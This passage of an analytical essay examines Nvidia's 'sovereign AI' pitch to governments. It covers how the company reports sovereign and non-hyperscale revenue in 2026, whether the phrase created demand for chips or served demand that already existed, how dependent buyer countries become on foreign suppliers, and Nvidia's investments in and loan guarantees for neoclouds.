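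On 20 May 2026 Nvidia began splitting its reported data-centre revenue into two parts, "hyperscale" and "AI clouds, industrial and enterprise". According to moomoo's *Nvidia Q1 FY2027 earnings conference call*, a machine-made transcript, hyperscale covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies and brought in $38 billion that quarter. The other part brought in $37 billion, and Kress described it as covering data centres and AI factories built specifically for AI "across industries and countries".

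Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked Huang why Nvidia had made the change. Huang said Nvidia wanted investors to understand its business better. He placed sovereign AI in the non-hyperscale part of the business, with companies that run AI on their own premises. He grouped these customers together because regulation or national security may prevent them from using a public cloud, and because many want one supplier to provide a complete system. They are also harder to sell to, since there are only five or six hyperscalers but, by his estimate, about 250,000 other companies.

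The new split makes sense as a description of Nvidia's sales work, since a ministry with secret data and a bank with strict regulators may well buy the same machine for similar reasons. But it is much less useful for working out what governments spend. The non-hyperscale part also includes neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which Kress named on the same call as one of the companies through which Nvidia would supply computing to Anthropic, the American AI developer. Revenue from an American neocloud that serves an American AI company now appears in the same total as revenue from Kazakhstan's supercomputer.

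In May, Kress still reported sovereign revenue separately, but only as a growth rate of more than 80 percent in a year. This can't be converted into dollars without the amount for the same quarter of the previous year. Over the same period, Nvidia's total revenue grew by 85 percent and its data-centre revenue by 92 percent. If sovereign revenue had grown by 90 percent or more, Kress would probably have said so. Its share of data-centre revenue had therefore most likely stopped rising and may have slipped a little. AI-cloud revenue, by contrast, had more than tripled.

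She added that nearly 40 countries, with a combined economic output of $50 trillion, now had Nvidia AI infrastructure. A month later, Meinhardt and colleagues counted 25 countries, relying on the label "AI factory". "AI infrastructure" is a looser term and can include machines that have nothing to do with a national programme.

Directly after a passage about computing for AI agents, Kress also estimated on this call a $200 billion market for Vera, Nvidia's new central processor. That estimate was unrelated to sovereign AI.

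In August Kress mentioned sovereign customers only as part of a group that also included regional neoclouds, companies' local computing and "air-gap" data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, as Estrada (2026) reported in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*. She said the group would represent roughly half of the data-centre business, and offered it as evidence that Nvidia's growth did not depend only on the hyperscalers. Estrada gives no separate amount for sovereign customers. Kress still used the word "sovereign" with investors, although Nvidia had by then removed it from the headline of its blog post about Huang's Dubai talk.

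Customers other than hyperscalers accounted for 49 percent of data-centre revenue in the quarter Nvidia reported in May. Estrada's figures for August put their share at 45 percent, with hyperscalers at $49 billion out of $89 billion. The August split is less certain because she also writes that hyperscale revenue grew by 13 percent in a quarter, which would have raised May's $38 billion to only about $43 billion.

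The November figures come from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion and the rest for $47.5 billion, or 44 percent of the two combined. The non-hyperscale part grew 195 percent in a year, which implies about $16 billion in the same quarter of 2025. It grew faster than hyperscale over the year, but hyperscale grew faster between May and November.

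The November summary has no line for sovereign customers. Kress presented these results as interim chief executive while Huang was out of the post, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Nvidia's highlights for the quarter included work with Australian data-centre companies on a planned build-out of up to two gigawatts by 2027, according to the press release reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. That item describes "AI factories" but does not call them sovereign.

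Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion for the final quarter would bring its total revenue for fiscal 2027 to about $424 billion. If sovereign revenue grew by 80 percent over the whole year, it would reach roughly $54 billion, or 13 percent of the total, a slightly smaller share than in fiscal 2026.

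## Did the phrase create demand for chips?

Nvidia's sovereign AI revenue roughly tripled in fiscal 2026, but that doesn't show why those customers bought. Critics have said that Huang's advice served Nvidia, that his phrase led governments to buy chips they would not otherwise have bought, and that the buyers became more dependent on foreign technology. Critics often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence.

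### Nvidia's motives

In *Feed me GPUs*, an undated response to the Dubai talk, Friedman doubted that sovereign AI would do much for a country like Andorra and argued that Huang's incentive was to stir up as much demand for GPUs as possible. Any head of a chip company has that incentive, but Nvidia also had more specific reasons to want governments as customers.

One was China, where export controls had cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales, according to a June 2025 piece by the Bloomberg columnist Lionel Laurent, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives. Laurent also cited an estimate that sovereign AI could add $10 billion to $15 billion a year to Nvidia's revenue, which would roughly make up for the loss. Sovereign revenue rose by more than that in fiscal 2026, by about $20 billion.

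Nvidia had another reason to sell to governments, because its largest customers, the hyperscalers, were designing their own chips. When a ministry rents computing from Google, the work may run on Google's chip, the TPU, and Nvidia then earns nothing from it. If a local telecoms company buys an Nvidia cluster to do the same work, Nvidia gets the sale. Nvidia therefore gains when a country moves from renting to owning, even if the country uses no more computing than before. Meinhardt and colleagues write that observers expect the hyperscalers to spend less on Nvidia's products over time. That had not happened by November 2026, when Nvidia's sales to them were growing faster than its other data-centre sales. But Nvidia relied on a handful of buyers for half its data-centre business, so it had good reason to look for others before they left.

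Huang could have had all these motives and still given good advice. Meinhardt and colleagues, who don't sell chips, also think countries need some computing of their own, but they recommend building it where it is critical and using foreign services where those are more efficient. Huang told governments to build infrastructure first and as fast as they could. His advice differs from theirs on how much to buy and how soon, which is where a seller's interest would be most likely to affect it.

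### How the phrase spread

Jang (2025), in *Exporting Autonomy, Importing Dependency*, analysed all 485 news articles in the Nexis Uni database that contained "sovereign AI" as of 19 April 2025. Jang used critical discourse analysis, which examines how the wording of texts serves powerful groups. The phrase first appeared in Britain, then spread to countries including India, South Korea, Germany, Australia and France. Jang found that Nvidia played a central role in shaping and amplifying the phrase as it turned to governments as customers. Public discussion largely left out continued American control of the chips, much of the software and the export licences.

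This is good evidence that Nvidia promoted the phrase, but weak evidence about its effect. The sample averages fewer than 20 articles a month over 26 months, and a search for the English words misses articles that use a French or German equivalent. Jang's two-page abstract doesn't give the number of articles that quote Nvidia, so readers can't judge how central the company was. Jang also didn't study chip orders. A phrase can spread because a company promotes it, or because governments are already spending money and journalists need a name for the spending.

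### What governments were already buying

Governments were buying large supercomputers before Huang's speeches. The European Union set up EuroHPC, a body that buys supercomputers together with member states, in 2018. Its Leonardo machine in Bologna opened in November 2022 with almost 14,000 Nvidia GPUs, more than 13 times as many as in Scaleway's cluster. But LUMI, a EuroHPC machine that opened in Finland the same year, uses GPUs from Nvidia's rival AMD, so Nvidia could not count on winning these public contracts.

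When Kress explained sovereign AI to investors in August 2025, one of her examples was the British supercomputer Isambard-AI. The British government had announced it in September 2023, two months before Huang told his Paris audience that every country needed sovereign AI. Nvidia therefore applied the label to at least one purchase that Huang's speeches could not have caused.

The UAE had also started early. A state research institute in Abu Dhabi released its Falcon 40B language model in May 2023 and the much larger Falcon 180B that September, training both on Nvidia GPUs rented from Amazon. The country therefore had a national language model before Huang recommended building one in Dubai. By May 2025 it was planning a one-gigawatt data-centre project on its own soil. Huang's pitch may have contributed to that change, but so may the worldwide success of ChatGPT and the UAE's improving relations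 with Washington.

*The sovereignty trap*, a July 2024 essay by Komaitis and colleagues at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, describes sovereign AI as Nvidia's attempt to turn growing demand from governments into a new market. It traces that demand to older disputes over who controls the internet, and notes that governments feared the United States could shut down critical digital services on its own. On this account, the demand already existed and Nvidia supplied a product for it.

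An earlier European campaign also suggests that a slogan can't do much alone. France and Germany once backed a "sovereign cloud" to protect their users' data from American and Chinese authorities. Laurent points out that American companies still supply about 70 percent of Europe's cloud services, and that the German military has signed a cloud deal with Google. European leaders had plenty of political will, but customers mostly kept buying what worked best. Nvidia was in a much better position because it used the word "sovereign" to sell the product that most AI developers already preferred.

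### What would separate creating demand from serving it

Budget papers and tenders would be the most useful evidence. If a ministry had planned to rent computing, or to adapt an open model on a small machine, and then ordered a large cluster after meeting Huang, that would suggest the sales pitch created the demand. An order that followed a plan from 2022 would suggest the demand already existed. Komaitis and colleagues list several ways for a country to pursue sovereign AI, including collecting data sets in its own languages and adjusting existing models. A switch from one of these cheaper routes to buying chips would be especially strong evidence that the pitch created demand.

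Huang met leaders in seven countries in the six months before Dubai. Researchers could also check whether those countries went on to buy more GPUs than unvisited countries that had similar budgets and plans before his trips. Without that matching, the comparison would mislead, because he presumably visited the countries most likely to buy.

Usage records would help too. If a cluster is busy soon after it opens, people probably wanted the computing, whereas long idle periods would suggest that someone had talked the buyer into too large a machine. Heavy use is weaker evidence of demand when access is free, as it is for many local users in Kazakhstan.

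Nvidia's sales figures don't show whether the phrase created demand. Sovereign revenue grew much faster than the rest of the business in fiscal 2026, so something was attracting national projects in particular. But Europeans were also growing more uneasy about American cloud companies, and the Gulf states were negotiating for export licences, both of which could also have contributed. Nvidia later removed "sovereign" from some of its web pages, but this wasn't a good test of whether the word mattered, because Huang kept using it elsewhere and Nvidia had by then stopped giving a dollar figure for these sales.

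Europe's share of the world's computing capacity is a rough measure of whether the pitch raised demand there. In June 2025 Huang predicted that European capacity would grow tenfold in two years. Laurent put Europe's share at 4.8 percent at the time, citing the research group Epoch AI. Sixteen months later, McHugh (2026), in *Nvidia CEO encourages Europe's lagging AI sector*, put it at about 5 percent, compared with 75 percent for the United States. If both figures were up to date, Europe bought chips at about the same pace as the rest of the world. However, McHugh gives no source and may be repeating an older estimate.

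Several governments had acted on their wish for national AI before they heard the phrase "sovereign AI" from Huang, so the evidence doesn't show that the phrase created that wish. It may still have changed what they bought. A minister who wants a model in the national language can rent GPUs for a few months, but one who believes the country must own its "national intelligence" is more likely to want a data centre. National data centres can also increase the total number of chips bought, because a country that keeps its computing at home has to buy enough for its own busiest days, while a hyperscaler can move work from a full data centre to a quiet one in another country.

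### Whether buyers become more dependent

Whether the phrase created demand depends partly on what the buyer would have done otherwise. A ministry that rents GPUs from an American cloud company depends on that company, on American law and, indirectly, on Nvidia. If it moves to a cluster owned by a local telecoms operator, it no longer needs the cloud company, but the cost of switching chips ties the operator more closely to Nvidia.

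The venture investor Benaich (2025), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding*, considers this a bad bargain. He describes a "sovereign AI paradox", in which countries that push harder for independence become more dependent. His main example is Stargate UAE, a $20 billion project that relies on American chips, software and infrastructure. He argues that countries also depend, less visibly, on foreign workers to label training data and on American tools to filter it. He sees little value in national models because better ones overtake them within months, as the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models overtook those of France's Mistral.

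Benaich shows that dependence remains, but not that it has grown. A country that starts building AI on a large scale acquires dependencies it didn't have before, but one that previously rented everything from an American company may end up with fewer. His point about models is also partly an argument for owning hardware, because a country with its own machine can download DeepSeek's latest model and run it domestically.

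In a June 2025 column, Laurent called what Nvidia offered Europe "sovereignty-as-a-service", a costly wrapper of autonomy around foreign technology. He put Nvidia's market share at 80 percent and noted that customers replace or update their chips every few years, so they have to keep going back to Nvidia. He also recalled that European search engines promoted as alternatives to Google relied on Microsoft's Bing and failed when Bing had an outage.

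Laurent reported that a panelist at a conference session he moderated compared sovereign AI to a national airline, whose passengers care about the flag and the service but not about who built the aircraft. Laurent answered that airlines can be relaxed about this because they can buy from Airbus as well as Boeing. Leevi Saari, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, gave him a less comforting comparison, to Europe's past reliance on Russian gas.

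The gas comparison fits a cloud service better than a GPU. Gas has to arrive every day, and a cloud company can cut off a customer overnight, but a machine in a national data centre keeps running if its supplier stops cooperating. The owner runs into trouble later, when it needs spare parts, software updates or the next generation of chips. That delay of a few years is an advantage if the country uses it to find another supplier.

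Huang made a related argument in a London interview in October 2026, reported in *Nvidia's European spending spree is about much more than Europe* (Nolan, 2026). He said sovereignty depends more on who controls the data, the service and the ability to advance the technology than on where the chips come from. He cared most that a country could run the service on its own. Local operators can meet the first two conditions, although Kazakhstan did not yet have full control of operations when its machine opened. The third is harder, because a country can improve a model whose weights it holds but not Nvidia's chips.

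Meinhardt and colleagues give the most balanced verdict, based on a survey of what Nvidia and four other American companies sell as sovereignty. They found that these products meet real needs, since many keep government records and citizens' data inside the country and many give local developers their first access to GPUs. But the products more often rearrange dependence than remove it, and they think a package covering everything from chips to models, such as Nvidia's, may deepen it. Switching to AMD or Intel would not remove the political worry either, because both are American.

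Local-language models are probably the strongest part of the case for sovereign AI. Developers such as Awarri in Nigeria and QazCode in Kazakhstan argue that a model trained elsewhere can't capture the nuances of their languages. Komaitis and colleagues, who otherwise criticize sovereign AI, accept that systems work better when developers build and test them where people will use them. Meinhardt and colleagues found that most such projects adapt American open-weight models. Adapting these models leaves a country much less dependent than buying chips does, since the American developer can't take back a model the country has already downloaded.

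Some defenders of sovereign AI want a country to have several suppliers and enough skill to bargain with each of them, rather than to be self-sufficient. Meinhardt and colleagues come close to this view when they define sovereignty as the capacity to shape and negotiate dependencies. A small country has little bargaining power with Nvidia, because losing an order of 500 GPUs would barely affect the company. EuroHPC's members gain more by buying jointly, and its choice of AMD for LUMI showed that it was willing to use another supplier. Benaich similarly urges governments to invest in "good enough" alternatives to Nvidia's chips. A single complete system from Nvidia does little for this kind of sovereignty, even if a local company runs it.

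Komaitis and colleagues worry instead about citizens' relationship with their own government. They argue that sovereign AI can weaken international cooperation on AI, leave the state as the only guarantor of people's rights, and give it a tool for spreading propaganda or identifying opponents as threats. China already censors the output of its domestic models. Local control, the main reply to Nvidia's critics, makes this problem worse, because a foreign supplier that can't interfere with a national system also can't stop a government from abusing it. The danger depends far more on the government than on the chips, and applies just as much to a country that buys from Huawei.

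### Nvidia's own money

By 2026 critics had a new reason to doubt the demand for Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia was paying for some of it. In October Huang toured Europe, from Paris on the 13th to a conference in Berlin on the 21st. Basu (2026), in *Nvidia's global power play*, reports that Huang announced stakes in four French and five British startups, unveiled a supercomputer in Sweden backed by the country's leading industrialists, and urged the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, to regulate less.

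Huang also said that Nvidia had invested $8 billion over the previous year, and he promised another $2 billion within a week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments*. trend.at's *Nvidia investiert 10 Milliarden in Europa* (2026) quotes him in Berlin putting the year's total at nearly $10 billion and saying that Nvidia had announced stakes in 14 startups in the past week. The article's summary wrongly says that the 14 startups received all of the $10 billion. For comparison, Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to Dina's *Nvidia plans $2B in European AI deals in the next week* (2026).

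Most of the startups these reports name don't run data centres. Doctolib provides digital healthcare services, Pigment makes business-planning software, and Agile Robots builds robots. They will spend part of Nvidia's money on staff and part on renting computing. Nolan expects much of the money to return to Nvidia, either through direct purchases or through data-centre companies that buy its chips. Nolan also thinks the investments make startups less likely to switch to Google's or Amazon's chips. The investments probably generate only a small part of Nvidia's sales.

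Financing companies that buy chips in bulk affects demand much more directly. One such company is the British neocloud Nscale, whose chief executive Huang told from a London stage that it had been a "zero" before he invested. McHugh describes the $10 billion as going to "startups and partners", which may include such companies, so the total doesn't show how much Nvidia spent in Europe on its own chip buyers.

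Nvidia can also support a buyer without investing in it. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the US Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability, describes one method. A young cloud company borrows to buy GPUs and offers them as collateral. The lender worries that the GPUs will soon be worth little, so the chipmaker guarantees their future value, which lets the cloud company borrow more and buy more chips. The chipmaker records the sale immediately but has to pay later if used GPUs become cheap, which is most likely when demand for new ones is also weak. Chip designers often own shares in the same borrowers, and the Fed calls the result "circular financing".

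The sums are far larger than the European investments. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for these companies. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), Nvidia also agreed to guarantee $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, after considering $250 billion, and OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia's equipment there. The two totals may overlap. Nvidia has not already spent either amount, because it pays on a guarantee only if the company it backs fails to meet its obligations.

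A guarantee can create demand more directly than a phrase, since it lets a company buy chips that no lender would otherwise have financed. But the largest known examples are American and offer little evidence about governments. A state company bought Kazakhstan's machine, and published accounts of the deal don't suggest that Nvidia financed it. Nvidia's financing is more of a concern in national plans that rely on neoclouds. Nvidia backs Nscale and CoreWeave, two of the three buyers in the 2025 British announcement.

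Basu reports that the shares and bonds of CoreWeave and other neoclouds had plunged by October 2026, and that governments could support demand for Nvidia's chips if these companies bought less. A neocloud eventually runs out of money if nobody rents its GPUs, but a government can use taxes to keep underused GPUs running for years. Governments are therefore safer customers in one respect, but their orders are weaker evidence that anyone needs the computing.

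On 17 November, Kress, then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was carefully considering which companies to help finance, and that the OpenAI guarantee would apply only once the project's financing, land, power and computing purchases were under way. Technopolis News cites reports that she had resisted Huang's increasingly ambitious deals before he left. He was back in charge six days later.
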